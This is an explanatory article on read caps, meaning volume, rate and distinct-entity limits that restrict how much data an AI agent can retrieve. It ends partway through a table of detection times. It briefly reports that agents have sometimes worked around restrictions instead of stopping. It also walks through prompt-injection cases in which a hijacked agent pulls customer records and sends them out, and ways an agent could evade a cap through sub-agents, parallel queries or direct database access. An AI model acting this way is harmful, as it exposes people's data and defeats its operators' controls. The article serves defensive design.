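# Limits on how much an AI agent may read: volume and rate caps as a safeguard

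## What a read cap is and what it is meant to prevent

A read cap is a numerical limit, enforced by software outside the model, on how much an AI agent may read or retrieve. An agent is a language model that works through a task by calling tools such as search, file access or database queries. Agents read much faster than the people whose work they take over, and their operators often give them access to far more data than any single task needs. A read cap leaves that access in place but limits how much of the data the agent can collect. It is meant to limit how many people's data is exposed if an attacker takes control of the agent or the agent goes wrong on its own.

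A customer-support agent at an online retailer might have access to a database of 1,000,000 customer records, one per customer. It handles 200 cases a day, and each case needs about five records, including that of the customer who wrote in and perhaps a duplicate account under an old email address or the record of a gift recipient. The agent therefore normally reads about 1,000 records a day, or 0.1% of the database. The retailer can't block access to the other 99.9%, because nobody knows in advance which customers will write in. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty for agents in general, noting that operators may grant more data than a task strictly needs so that the agent can search it for the relevant part.

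### How an agent reads

In the usual arrangement, which *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (2026) describes, the model reaches the database only through a program called the harness, which connects it to its prompts, context and tools. The model writes a tool call, such as a query for the account with a certain email address. The harness sends the call to the database and adds the result to the context window, which is the text the model uses to produce its next step. The agent repeats this cycle of reasoning, calling a tool and observing the result until it finishes the task or reaches a resource limit.

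Every read is a separate request that passes through ordinary software, which can count it or refuse it. However, the agent loop itself does not limit how much a request can return. An unfiltered query for a million rows can be shorter than a query for one. The rows also do not have to enter the context window. An agent that can run code can write a query's output straight to a file or a web address, so a counter at the database will record reads that a count of the model's text would miss.

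### How reading turns into harm

The best-documented route is prompt injection, in which an attacker writes instructions into text the agent will read, such as an email, a web page or a file, and the model follows them as if they came from its operator. An agent in this state is called hijacked. *MATRA* (2026), a method for mapping the weak points of agent systems, describes a case very close to the support example. A malicious customer sends an email with instructions to query other customers' records and send out the results. The agent can send them by email, by a network command, or inside the address of an image that the recipient's chat program fetches automatically. All of this happens within a single turn of the agent, so an employee has little chance to step in. *A2AS* (2025) describes an office version in which one email makes an assistant pull a customer list from the sales database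 and mail it to the attacker. Moving data to a place or person with no authority to have it is called exfiltration.

Attacks broadly similar to those two scenarios have succeeded in tests. *Who Asked for My Data?* (2026) examined agents that operate a phone for the user. A malicious app obtained data from other apps through the agent in 94.44% of attempts, even though the phone's protections still restricted the app's direct access to that data.

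A misaligned agent pursues aims that its operator did not intend, without an outside attacker directing it. Its credentials are valid, and there is no planted text for a filter to catch. There is much less evidence about bulk reading by misaligned agents than about bulk reading caused by prompt injection. A read cap is still relevant because it works even if no one knows why the agent is reading.

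Finally, an agent can make a mistake. The support agent, looking for one order, might forget the filter, receive the whole customer table, and paste it into a ticket that every contractor can open. Baek, Noh and their co-authors, at the AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea, gave three agents 12 routine tasks with no attacker present, several of them in customer service. The types of failure they list include excessive database queries and retrieving records outside the task. Between 15.0% and 58.3% of runs were fully correct and fully safe, depending on the model, the set of scenarios and the institute running the test. Those figures cover every kind of mishandling, and a volume cap would not prevent many of them, such as telling a customer about an internal risk flag on the account.

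Even an ordinary error message can lead an agent to read too much. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) tested agents whose requested web address returned "not found". In 83.3% of runs without a defence, the agents then behaved unsafely, for example by probing paths nobody had requested or widening the search beyond what the user had authorised.

### Volume caps, rate caps and distinct-entity caps

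A volume cap limits how much an agent may read in total over a task, a session, a day or the lifetime of an account. The retailer might allow 50 records per case, ten times the usual need. One hijacked case could then expose at most 50 customers, whatever instructions the injected text contained.

A read cap has to count the total read across all requests. *memorywire* (2026), a specification for how agents store and recall memories, limits a single recall to 1,000 items but doesn't limit the number of recalls. Its security analysis lists as a remaining risk that a caller with the right identifier can therefore extract everything the agent has stored. With a limit of that kind, an agent could read the retailer's entire database in 1,000 requests.

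A rate cap limits how much an agent may read per unit of time, often with a bucket algorithm, a counter that refills at a fixed pace. At 100 records a minute, copying the retailer's database takes 10,000 minutes, or just under seven days. That delay helps only if someone uses it to notice the copying and stop it. *OpenPort Protocol* (2026), a specification for agents' access to tools, requires rate limits on each credential so that a thief with a stolen key cannot "rapidly enumerate or exfiltrate data". It limits requests, however, so a request that returns 10,000 rows counts the same as a request that returns one. Rate caps and volume caps also overlap, since a volume cap that resets every midnight is in effect a slow rate cap.

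A distinct-entity cap counts different people, accounts or files, so repeated reads of the same one do not add to the total. The support agent may open one customer's record thirty times during a difficult complaint, and a plain count of reads would count all thirty against its limit. Plain counts can also be too lenient. *FactGate* (Wu, 2026) describes a gateway that sits between an agent and a database and counts the distinct facts it has released. Wu ran a fixed series of 100 queries under several budgets, each set at about 70% of what the full series would use. Under the budgets on rows and on queries, the gateway released all 18 underlying facts, while under the budget on distinct facts it stopped at 12. Of the 100 queries, 84 requested no new facts, so a budget of 70 queries had ample room for the other 16. A less repetitive series would show a smaller gap.

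These limits give little protection if they are only instructions to the model. *Agentic Security* (2026), a study of agents that test computer systems for weaknesses, calls a limit in a system prompt "a request rather than a control". Such a limit can fail because of random variation in the model's output, an overfull context, or injected text. Injected text is the decisive problem here, because a hijacked agent has by definition begun to follow someone else's instructions.

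### Permissions, sending limits and spending limits

Permissions determine which data an agent may read. The retailer can and should hide card numbers from the support agent. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing agents, recommends giving agents no personal data "unless strictly required". But the support agent needs personal data to do its job, and each time it needs data about a different customer. If it has permission to look up any one customer, it can look up all of them in turn. Wu points out that an agent can split a large request into pages, retries and rewordings that are each permitted, and that a check on individual queries doesn't track the total. A standard database permission system allowed every query in Wu's series of 100.

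A sending limit, also called an egress or upload limit, restricts the data that may leave a system. Data-loss prevention products, which flag or block transfers above set thresholds, mostly act on outgoing data. Their weakness is that data can leave a system by many routes. In the *MATRA* scenario, cutting off the agent sandbox's network access blocked one route but left email and the image trick open. A read cap acts before the data reaches any of these routes, but it must cover every means by which the agent can read data.

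Both kinds of limit restrict how much an agent does, but not which actions it takes. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) demonstrates this with a formal example in which a monitor allows the agent one outgoing message per run. An injected instruction makes the agent use that message to send a password-reset code to the attacker, and the monitor then blocks the legitimate message the user wanted. A read cap of 50 records has the same weakness, because it doesn't restrict whose records the agent reads.

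Spending limits cap tokens (the word fragments used to measure text), tool calls or money. *Persistent Billable State* (2026) proposes them against attacks that run up the operator's bill, and its strict setting allows 20,000 tokens per session and ten tool calls in total. Such limits also restrict reading as a side effect. If a customer record takes 100 tokens, at most 200 records fit into that session's context. But an agent that can send query results straight to a file, which uses almost no tokens, could save far more records than that in ten calls. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes quotas on tokens, running time and calls as a way to keep services available, and notes that they lower output quality and need careful tuning. An operator who already has such quotas may have some protection against bulk reading, but nobody chose their level for that purpose.

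### Earlier forms of the idea

Limits on reading are older than AI agents. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards for computer systems from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), includes a control against unauthorised data mining, AC-23. One technique it lists is "limiting the number and frequency of database queries to increase the work factor", which is the effort needed to determine what the database contains. This is a volume cap and a rate cap, with queries as the unit. The entry also suggests notifying staff of unusual queries, and it is aimed at insiders, who may mine an organisation's data to exfiltrate it. A neighbouring control, AC-25, describes the sort of enforcement point that a cap would need, one that is tamper-proof, always in the path of a request, and small enough to analyse and test completely.

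This is good evidence that security specialists considered the idea sensible, but rather weak evidence that it works. AC-23 gives no figures for where to set a limit or how much loss a limit prevents. csf.tools' *AC-23* page shows that the control is also absent from the Low, Moderate and High baselines, the standard starting sets of safeguards for systems of different sensitivity. An organisation can therefore adopt a whole baseline without limiting queries.

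Wu traces the cumulative approach to work on statistical databases in 1979 and 1980, which studied how a series of permitted queries can together reveal protected data. In 2004 JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, proposed that access decisions should explicitly account for acceptable risk. Du and colleagues build on that report. They note that few systems ever adopted its approach, and suggest that ordinary permissions may have been good enough for human users, because most employees act in good faith, fear the consequences of misconduct, and can only work so fast. An agent does not fear consequences and works at machine speed. The argument is plausible, and it probably explains why several designs from 2026 have returned to running totals. Besides FactGate and RATION, these include *PlanTwin* (2026), which adds up the information disclosed to a remote planning model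 about each object and blocks further disclosure beyond a threshold.

### What would show that a cap works

A read cap should be judged by how much it reduces the operator's losses at a given level of usefulness. If L₀ is the expected number of records lost without the cap and L₁ the expected number lost with it, the reduction is 1 − L₁/L₀. That figure means little unless the agent completes about the same share of its legitimate tasks with the cap as without it, since a cap of zero would prevent all loss but also keep the agent from doing any work.

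The condition about usefulness is easy to neglect because an agent that reads little can look safe. *AgentPrivArena* (2026) tracked sensitive items through agents' work and found that, without protective measures, 79.2% of the items reached the agent's context, and agents disclosed at least one in 46.8% of tasks. The model that read the smallest share of the items, 62.4%, was not the one that leaked least. According to the paper, reading little can be a sign of poor exploration.

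No published experiment appears to answer the question directly. Such an experiment would hijack agents with access to a large database, vary only the cap on records, and measure records lost and tasks completed.

Wu comes closest, with a pilot of 36 runs on a table of ten expense entries. Half the runs had only database permissions, and half also had FactGate's cumulative budget. On an honest reporting task, the agents were right in all nine runs under each arrangement. With the budget, FactGate refused their attempt to list everything, and they then asked for only the rows they needed. On a second task, the agents had to work out the largest expense, 1,910, although their rules allowed them only to count rows. They repeatedly asked how many entries exceeded a given amount. They narrowed the answer to an interval with a median width of 0.4 with permissions alone and 625 with the budget added.

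So the budget weakened the extraction without making the honest task's results less correct. But the table had ten rows, the budget protected a single number, and the experimenter assigned the probing task openly instead of injecting it. A less encouraging simulation in the same work tested eight budget sizes. The smallest that allowed all 23 legitimate statements in a separate reporting series was also the smallest that let the probe recover the secret exactly.

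Du and colleagues tested a broader control, RATION, which keeps running totals of an agent's tool calls, of calls that change data or contact third parties, and of tokens. When a total exceeds the 95th percentile of earlier harmless runs, the monitor holds the next call and prompts the agent to reconsider. On the AgentDyn benchmark, other controls had already cut the share of successful attacks from 53.7% to 5.9%, and adding these thresholds cut it to 1.4%. When there was no attack, task completion fell from 70.0% to 63.3%, a drop well within the margin of error. On the telecom part of another benchmark, DTap, the thresholds left attack success unchanged at 6.4%. RATION does not count records, and its thresholds rise by half after each intervention, so the results are better evidence about running totals in general than about read caps.

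A limit on output may well do more than a limit on input to prevent accidental disclosure in an answer. In *MedPriv-Bench* (2026), a test of privacy in medical question answering, giving the model three retrieved passages instead of one raised leakage only moderately, while limiting the answer to 100 words cut leakage from 54.6% to 14.8%. This probably does not carry over to bulk theft, where the amount read can range from five records to a million and the attacker chooses how the data leaves.

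For now, the case for read caps rests on arithmetic, related experiments such as these, and practice with people and databases. The arithmetic is the strongest part, because a limit of 50 records per case holds whatever the agent is trying to do, provided that the system counts every read and the attacker cannot open more cases.

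## What is counted and how the limit is enforced

A limit of 50 records per case works only if the software that counts the agent's reads (the meter) counts every read and uses a sensible unit. The unit matters because a database can return the same 10,000 email addresses as 10,000 rows or as a single row. The meter has to count every read because an agent that has reached its limit can often get more data by starting a second session, sending several queries at once or finding a copy of the data in another system.

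### Units

An operator can count requests, bytes, text tokens, rows, distinct people, or records weighted by sensitivity. The table shows four reads by the retailer's support agent, measured in each of the first five units. The figures are based on assumed sizes of 400 bytes or 100 text tokens for a full customer record, and 30 bytes or ten tokens for an email address.

| What the agent reads | Requests | Bytes | Text tokens | Rows or files | Distinct customers |
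|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One customer's record, 30 times during a complaint | 30 | 12 kB | 3,000 | 30 | 1 |
| The email addresses of 10,000 customers | 1 | 300 kB | 100,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| The same addresses, which the database joins into one cell | 1 | 300 kB | 100,000 | 1 | 10,000 |
| A long product manual | 1 | 4 MB | 100,000 | 1 | 0 |

Requests are easy to count, but one request can carry almost any amount of data. Gegenhuber, Frenzel and colleagues (2025), in *Hey there! You are using WhatsApp*, tested how many accounts they could look up by phone number, and packed 50,000 numbers into each query. They checked about 7,000 numbers a second per session, or between eight and nine queries a minute, so a limit of ten queries a minute on each session would not have slowed them. With batches of that size, 20 queries would cover every customer of the retailer. A request limit still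 helps against an agent that asks many questions with tiny answers, as in Wu's pilot.

The size of data in bytes has little to do with how many people the data concerns. A cap of 1 MB would block the product manual but allow more than 30,000 email addresses. Counting text tokens has the same problem, since the manual and the 10,000 addresses each come to 100,000 tokens.

Oracle's database has a built-in read limit that works rather like a byte count. Oracle's *CREATE PROFILE* documentation describes one setting for the number of data blocks a session may read, from memory or disk, and another for a single call. A block is a fixed-size piece of storage, commonly 8 kilobytes. At that size it would hold about 20 of the retailer's records, and the whole customer table would fill about 50,000 blocks. A sample profile in an older Oracle manual allows 1,000 blocks per call and leaves the session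 total at its default, which is initially unlimited according to a 2002 O'Reilly reference book. Under that profile, an agent could copy the retailer's table in about 50 calls of 20,000 records each. But Oracle would abort a legitimate search for one customer by a field without an index, because the database would have to scan all 50,000 blocks. The setting belongs to a family of limits on processor time, connection time and memory, and it measures the load on the database rather than how much the agent learns.

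Counting rows comes closer to measuring what the retailer cares about, but the count can be too low, as the third line of the table shows. Standard database functions can join a whole column of values into one cell, and the result then counts as one row. The meter should therefore count the records the database used to build the answer. Alternatively, the operator can limit the agent to prepared queries whose output has a fixed form.

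A query can also reveal information that its output doesn't contain. *Data Leakage Quantification* (Vavilis, Petković and Zannone, 2014) gives the example of a request for the medication of all patients with HIV. The result lists only medicines, but the reader also learns the diagnosis, so the paper counts the search condition as leaked data.

Distinct customers are the natural unit for a limit on how many people one incident can expose. Each customer needs a stable identifier, or someone with two email addresses will be counted twice. The count treats every customer alike and doesn't measure how much the agent reads about each one, so once the support agent has opened a customer's delivery address, it can read ten years of that customer's orders without using any more of its limit.

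### Weighting records by sensitivity

Vavilis and colleagues use three alerts at a hospital to show that retrieving more records is not always more severe. In the first, a doctor retrieves the names and addresses of 10,000 patients. In the second, a doctor working after hours retrieves the names and diseases of 200 patients. In the third, a researcher retrieves 500 anonymised records of patients with HIV. The third alert ranks above the second by row count, but Vavilis and colleagues rank the second as more severe because nobody can readily connect the anonymised records to a person.

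Harel, Shabtai, Rokach and Elovici (2012), in *M-score*, proposed a measure that takes such differences into account, the misuseability weight. It estimates how much damage a person could do with the data that a system has shown them. The calculation has four steps:

1. Give every sensitive value a weight between 0 and 1.
2. Add up the weights in each record, and treat any sum above 1 as 1.
3. Divide by the number of people in the source table who share the record's identifying traits, such as job, city and sex. A record that fits only one person keeps its full score.
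4. Take the highest record score and multiply it by n^(1/x), where n is the number of records and x is a setting of at least 1 that determines how much quantity matters.

*tkl-Score* (Eng, 2020) works through an example with four patients. The version below keeps the same patients but uses only two of the sensitive columns, with weights from Vavilis and colleagues.

| Patient | Disease and medicine | Sum of weights | Sum after the ceiling of 1 | People with the same traits | Record score |
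|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male lawyer, Edmonton | HIV, antiretroviral | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Male lawyer, Edmonton | Hypertension, statin | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Female lawyer, Edmonton | Flu, paracetamol | 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.1 |
| Female lawyer, Edmonton | Flu, paracetamol | 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.1 |

The highest record score is 0.5. With x = 1, the M-score is 4 × 0.5 = 2. With x = 10, it is only 0.574, because quantity then has little effect. Eng obtains the same two results from the full set of columns.

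The M-score is an awkward unit for a cap. It depends only on the number of records and the most sensitive record. If two men with heart disease on beta-blockers replaced the two women with flu, and each again shared his traits with one other person, the score would still be 2. Vavilis and colleagues show this with four tables of clearly different sensitivity that all score 2.000. Their alternative, L-Severity, drops the ceiling of 1 and adds up the record scores. It gives 1.8 for the table above and 3.1 for the version with the heart patients. They compared L-Severity with the judgements of security experts on ten leaks, and its results matched theirs fully on seven and partly on two, though this is a small test. L-Severity is also much better suited to a running total. If an agent fetched the two men and the two women in the table above in separate queries, its M-scores would be 1 and 0.2,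 which add up to 1.2 instead of 2. Its L-Severity total would be 1.8 however it split its reading.

When the setting x is 10, a million records score only about four times as much as one equally sensitive record. That may be reasonable for deciding which alert to investigate first, but it would make a volume cap useless, so x should be 1 for a cap.

Somebody also has to choose the weights. Harel and colleagues favour pairwise comparison, in which an expert judges the values two at a time. Eng objects that the work grows with the square of the number of values, so a column with 20 possible values needs 190 comparisons. Vavilis and colleagues reduce the work by letting a value inherit the weight of its category, then raising that weight if something more sensitive can be inferred from the value. In their model, a patient on antiretroviral medicine has a 90% chance of having HIV, which has a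 weight of 100 on their scale, so the medicine gets a weight of at least 90 even if nobody has labelled it.

Researchers have also used the score to control access, not only to measure exposure. *Dynamic sensitivity-based access control* (2011) proposed using the M-score to assign an access class to each set of database rows as a user requests it. Vartanian and Shabtai extended the measure to text in *TM-Score* because ordinary leak prevention ignores that an insider gradually sees more and more sensitive data with permission. The same reason applies equally to agents.

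The retailer probably doesn't need the full method. Its records include names, so each one identifies a single person and step 3 changes nothing. Two or three weights would provide most of the benefit, with an ordinary record counting as one unit and a record with, say, medical purchases counting as ten.

### Counting distinct customers in little memory

For a limit of 50 customers per case, the meter can keep a list, since fifty eight-byte identifiers take up only 400 bytes. Lists take up a lot of memory when a service tracks very large numbers of users over long periods. WhatsApp, which tracks how many distinct accounts each user looks up, now uses approximate counters instead. Such a counter, or sketch, estimates the number of distinct items without storing them.

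*HyperLogLog* (2007), by Flajolet, Fusy and colleagues, describes the best-known sketch. It uses a hash function, which turns an identifier into a string of bits that looks random but is always the same for that identifier. The sketch consists of m small numbers called registers. When the agent reads a customer's record, the meter hashes the customer number and uses the first few bits to select a register. It then finds the position of the first 1 in the remaining bits and stores that position in the register if it is larger than the number already there.

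Suppose there are four registers and a customer's hash begins 010001. The first two bits, 01, select the second register. In the remaining bits, 0001, the first 1 is in fourth place, so the register is set to 4 unless it already holds 4 or more. If the agent reads the same customer again, the hash is the same and no register changes, so the repeated read doesn't raise the count, as a distinct-entity cap requires.

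The estimate works because long runs of zeros are rare. On average, one hash in 16 has remaining bits that start with 0001, so a register holding 4 suggests that roughly 16 different customers have passed through it. A single register is unreliable, since one unusual hash can push it far too high. The formula therefore combines all of them:

E = α × m² / (2^(−M₁) + 2^(−M₂) + … + 2^(−Mₘ))

Here E is the estimated number of distinct customers and M₁ to Mₘ are the numbers in the registers. The constant α, about 0.72 when m is large, corrects a systematic bias. The formula is a form of harmonic mean, which limits the effect of a few very high values.

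The sketch's typical error is about 1.04/√m of the true count, where m is the number of registers. With 2,048 registers, the error is about 2.3%, and the sketch fits into 1.5 kilobytes even for counts above a billion. To be nearly certain that the agent stops before it reaches 10,000 distinct customers, an operator should set the meter to stop it at an estimate of about 9,300, which allows for an error three times the typical size.

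Sketches from several agents are also easy to combine. Taking the largest number in each register gives the sketch of everything the agents have read together, and a customer whom two agents have read counts once. The error calculation of Flajolet and colleagues assumes that the hashes behave like random numbers. This assumption is riskier in security than in statistics, because an attacker who knew the hash function could in principle choose customers whose hashes leave the registers unchanged. Mixing a secret key into the hash would make that choice much harder.

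### The token bucket

A common way to enforce a rate cap is the token bucket. Its tokens have nothing to do with text tokens, so the word "credits" is clearer. The bucket has a capacity of B credits and gains r credits per unit of time until it is full. If one record costs one credit, the meter handles each query as follows:

1. It adds the credits that have accrued since the last query, but never lets the balance exceed B.
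2. It compares the balance with the price of the query.
3. If the balance covers the price, it subtracts the price and lets the query through. Otherwise it refuses the query or makes it wait.

An agent can read at most B + rT in time T, because it starts with at most B credits and gains at most rT more, and its balance cannot fall below zero.

Suppose the retailer sets B at 500 records and r at 100 records an hour. The support agent reads 1,000 records in an eight-hour day, or 125 an hour, so the balance falls from 500 to 300 by the evening and refills overnight. If an attacker hijacks the agent while the bucket is full, the agent can read 500 records at once and 100 an hour after that. It can read at most 2,900 in the first 24 hours, and would need more than 400 days to read the whole database. An operator can therefore adjust B to limit how much is lost at once, and separately adjust r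 to limit how much is lost over time.

A fixed window is simpler. The meter counts reads and resets to zero at a set time, such as midnight. A limit of 2,400 records per calendar day has the same long-run rate as the bucket, but an agent can read 4,800 records within a few minutes by reading 2,400 just before midnight and 2,400 just after. The bucket would have released little more than 500 in that time.

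A lifetime quota is a bucket that never refills. The total can never exceed the bucket's capacity, B, however patient the attacker is, so the quota suits a single case or task. It suits a permanent agent less well, because at 1,000 records a day, legitimate work would use up a lifetime quota of 50,000 in 50 days, and somebody would then have to renew it. If renewal becomes routine, the quota becomes a fixed window with a longer period.

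### Where the meter has to be

A hijacked agent can ignore a limit in its prompt. A meter in the harness is better but can still miss reads. If the agent can run code that has the database password, the code's queries go straight to the database, and the harness counts only one call to run a program.

Any limit in the caller's own software can be bypassed, as the WhatsApp study shows. Earlier researchers had looked up phone numbers through the official app, whose user interface restricted them. Gegenhuber and colleagues avoided those restrictions by using a reverse-engineered connection to WhatsApp's servers.

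The meter therefore belongs in the database or in a gateway that is the only route to it, as in Wu's FactGate. With a gateway, the operator must keep the database password out of the agent's reach and configure the database to accept connections only from the gateway. The meter must also count each result against the limit before releasing it, because if it counts afterwards, the data may already have left by the time it detects the excess.

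Most companies have more than one copy of their customer data. Besides its database, the retailer may keep customers' details in a search index, a ticket archive, a reporting system and old spreadsheets. If each of the five had a separate limit of 50, the agent could read 250 different customers' details in one case. To prevent that, all five need to count reads in a shared ledger that identifies customers in the same way. This takes considerable integration work, and an operator who can't do it should at least deny the agent access to the copies it doesn't need.

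### Whose total a read counts towards

Many agents can start sub-agents, which are copies of the model that work on parts of a task. If each sub-agent has its own allowance of 50 records, an agent that starts 20 of them can read 1,000 records for a single case. Sub-agents working on the same case should therefore share that case's allowance.

A limit on each case doesn't limit the number of cases. An attacker who sends the retailer 100 emails may hijack 100 cases and obtain 5,000 records. A limit on each customer account helps only if accounts are hard to create. A limit on the total for the whole fleet of agents applies however the attacker divides the work among cases or accounts. But if it is the only limit, one hijacked agent could use up all the agents' credits and stop the retailer's customer service.

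Several limits usually apply at once. Each read counts towards separate limits for the case, the person or account behind it, and the whole fleet of agents, and it goes ahead only if all of them have allowance left. The case limit keeps one hijacked agent from using up the shared allowance, and the fleet limit restrains an attacker who opens many cases. An employee's total should include the reads of all the agents they use. Otherwise, an employee who wants to steal data could start a new agent each time the last one used up its allowance.

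### Reserving credits before a read

Agents often send several queries at once, which can defeat a meter that checks the balance before each query and subtracts credits afterwards. Suppose 50 credits remain and the agent sends ten queries together, each for 50 records. The meter checks all ten before any has finished, so the balance is still 50 each time and every query is allowed. The agent receives 500 records, and the balance falls to minus 450.

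To prevent this, the meter has to reserve credits before the read, checking the balance and subtracting from it in one step that no other query can interrupt. It first sets a maximum number of rows for the query, which limits how many credits the query can use. It then deducts that many credits, runs the query and returns any unused credits. In the example, the first query would take all 50 credits and the other nine would fail. If the connection breaks halfway, the deduction should stand, because the agent may already have received some of the data.

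Distinct-entity caps need an extra step because the customers a query will return aren't known until it has run. The gateway can fetch the result, compare the customer numbers with its list, count the new ones toward the cap, and only then pass the result on.

Reservation can block legitimate work. Ten lookups that could each return 50 records but normally return one will need 500 credits reserved for a moment, and the meter may reject some of the lookups even though the agent needs only ten records. A tight maximum on each type of query prevents most of these rejections. A lookup by order number, for instance, never needs to return more than one row.

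### A published example applied to the retailer

*Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* (Huang, 2025), an article published by the industry body Cloud Security Alliance, gives figures for a fraud-detection agent. The agent may send at most 100,000 queries an hour, and the system raises an alert when one session reads more than 50,000 customer records. For agents under closer human supervision, Huang suggests a limit of about 100 queries a minute and an alert above 10,000 records per session.

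These figures would give the retailer very little protection. If every query returned one record, an agent sending 100,000 queries an hour would copy the database in ten hours. If each query returned ten records, it would take one hour. At the slower speed, the alert would come after half an hour, when the agent had read the records of 5% of all customers, as many as it normally reads in 50 working days. An agent that began a new session after every 50,000 records could copy everything in 20 sessions without setting off the alert. The stricter pair of figures would give more protection. At 100 single-record queries a minute, a full copy would take almost seven days and the alert would come after 100 minutes, but an agent could still avoid the alert by splitting the copy into 100 sessions of 10,000 records.

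Huang's main example is an agent that analyses millions of transactions a day, for which 100,000 queries an hour may be close to normal use. The same numbers would be a poor template for other agents. The article also combines the limits with monitoring for unusual behaviour and automatic withdrawal of access. The gaps between sessions would be a problem with limits of any size, but a daily cap on each agent's total would close most of them.

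### What happens at the limit

The simplest response is to refuse. When a user exceeds one of Oracle's resource limits, the database aborts the operation, undoes the current statement and returns an error, according to O'Reilly. If a meter instead silently cut the result off at 50 rows, an agent might treat the partial list as complete and tell a customer that an order doesn't exist. A refusal also lets an honest agent try a narrower query, as the agents in Wu's pilot did. The message should probably omit the exact balance and refill time, because a hijacked agent could use them to pace its reading.

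Slowing the agent down is gentler than refusing the query. The meter holds the query until enough credits have accrued, so legitimate work finishes late instead of failing. This suits an overnight report better than a chat where a customer is waiting. However, a hijacked agent also gets its data eventually, unless someone notices the delay or a volume cap stops it.

Another option is to let an employee approve exceptions, since some cases do need more than 50 records. Hospitals have a comparable rule, called breaking the glass, which lets doctors bypass access controls in an emergency. Vavilis and colleagues warn that staff can use it so often that a hospital's leak detection produces hundreds of alerts, too many to examine properly. An approval step on a read cap could have the same problem if ordinary work triggers it. The person approving should see the meter's figures for how many records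 the agent has read and how many it is requesting, because a hijacked agent might write any justification the attacker suggests.

An alert like the one in Huang's example stops nothing until someone acts on it, so it works better as an early warning below a firm limit. The retailer could, for example, notify its security staff when a case reaches 20 customers, require approval at 50, and refuse anything above 200 even with approval. Huang also describes a system that automatically reduces the agent's autonomy after a warning sign, alerts the security team, and restores the earlier level only after a person has reviewed the case.

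Anthropic reported in October 2026 that agents have sometimes worked around restrictions instead of stopping. Microsoft's September 2026 draft code of conduct for its models requires a model to fail the task rather than work around a restriction. Operators can't yet count on that, so the search index and the ticket archive should also refuse an agent that has reached its limit at the database.

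## How much loss a cap prevents before someone notices

A rate cap only slows a hijacked agent down, so the number of records the cap protects depends on how soon someone stops the agent. Four quantities determine the loss: the number of records in the database (N), the capacity of the token bucket (B), its refill rate (r) and the time to detection (T). T runs from the start of the harmful reading until someone or something stops the agent, so it includes the time staff take to respond to an alert.

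### The loss formula

The token bucket limits an agent to B + rT records in time T, and the database holds only N:

loss ≤ min(N, B + rT)

Suppose the retailer keeps a capacity of 500 records but sets the refill rate at 200 an hour, above the 125 an hour that the support agent needs during its working day. If a theft lasts 24 hours, the attacker gets at most 5,300 records. Reading all 1,000,000 would take 208 days.

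Nobody knows T in advance, so it makes sense to treat it as random. The simplest assumption is that the chance of catching the agent is the same every hour, however long the theft has already lasted. T then has an exponential distribution, and the probability that the agent is still reading after time t is e^(−t/τ), where τ is the mean time to detection. The agent takes the first B records at once. After that it gains r records an hour until someone stops it or the database runs out, which happens at time (N − B)/r. Adding up those hourly gains, each weighted by the probability that the agent is still reading, gives the expected loss:

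expected loss = B + rτ(1 − e^(−(N−B)/(rτ)))

The part in brackets corrects for the agent running out of records. With a mean time to detection of one day, the correction is negligible and the expected loss is about 5,300 records. With a mean of 90 days, B + rτ is 432,500 records, and the correction reduces the expected loss to about 390,000.

| Mean time to detection | One account | Ten accounts, each with its own bucket | One account with a lifetime quota of 50,000 |
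|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 700 | 7,000 | 700 |
| 1 day | 5,300 | 53,000 | 5,300 |
| 90 days | 390,000 | 894,000 | 47,000 |
| Never | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 50,000 |

Without a cap, every figure in the table would probably be close to 1,000,000, because an agent could copy the whole 400 MB customer table in minutes. The rate cap therefore prevents 99.5% of the loss if detection takes a day on average, 61% if it takes 90 days, and none of it if nobody ever notices.

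The third column assumes each of the ten accounts reads different customers' records from the others. After one day, ten accounts have read ten times as many records as one. After 90 days they have read only 2.3 times as many, because they have read most of the database by then. A limit on the whole fleet would stop the loss from growing with the number of accounts, though it would have to be high enough for all the agents' legitimate work.

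Unlike a rate cap, a lifetime quota matters most when detection is slow, and it then provides nearly all the protection. It makes no difference when detection is quick, because the agent never reaches it. Replacing N with the quota gives the expected loss. With these settings, an agent reading at full speed would use up its 50,000 records in about ten days instead of the usual 50, so an early request for renewal is a warning sign, provided that the person who renews the quota checks the date.

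Most of the loss comes from the 500 records the agent can take at once (B) if the theft lasts less than two and a half hours, and from the refill (r) if it lasts longer. A retailer whose software can stop an agent within minutes should therefore mainly reduce B, and one that relies on a weekly review of the logs should mainly reduce r.

The formula treats T as independent of the cap, which is probably its weakest assumption. A hijacked agent that reads 4,800 records a day stands out against a normal 1,000, but under a cap of 1,100 it would look merely busy. If detection then took more than about four times as long, more records would be lost under the tighter cap than under the looser one. But an attacker who hasn't learned the limit will run into it, and each refusal can trigger an alert. The formula is otherwise pessimistic, because it assumes that the agent starts with a full bucket, never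 reads the same record twice and drops its normal work entirely. An attacker who keeps the agent answering customers to avoid suspicion has only about 3,800 of the 4,800 daily reads left for the theft.

### Measured detection times

Surveys of real break-ins give values for T that range from days to more than a year. The shortest come from firms that investigate incidents for their clients. Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) reports a median of three days between the start of an attack and its detection, across 661 cases from November 2024 to October 2025. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), which covers investigations during 2025, reports a median of 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days for espionage and for North Korean IT workers, and cases involving the stealthy malware BRICKSTORM averaged 393 days.

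Other studies survey organisations that have had an incident. Ponemon Institute's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks* (2026) found that 354 organisations took an average of 67 days to contain an incident caused by an insider. In IBM's annual study of 602 breaches between March 2025 and February 2026, organisations took an average of 247 days to identify and contain a breach, according to Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026).

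The table shows what the retailer would lose at each of these speeds, with one hijacked account, a capacity of 500 and a refill of 200 an hour. Half of all thefts last no longer than the median, so half lose no more than B + r × the median, however detection times vary. For an average, the figure comes from the exponential formula.

| Source | Measure | Days | Records lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophos | Median, all cases | 3 | 14,900 |
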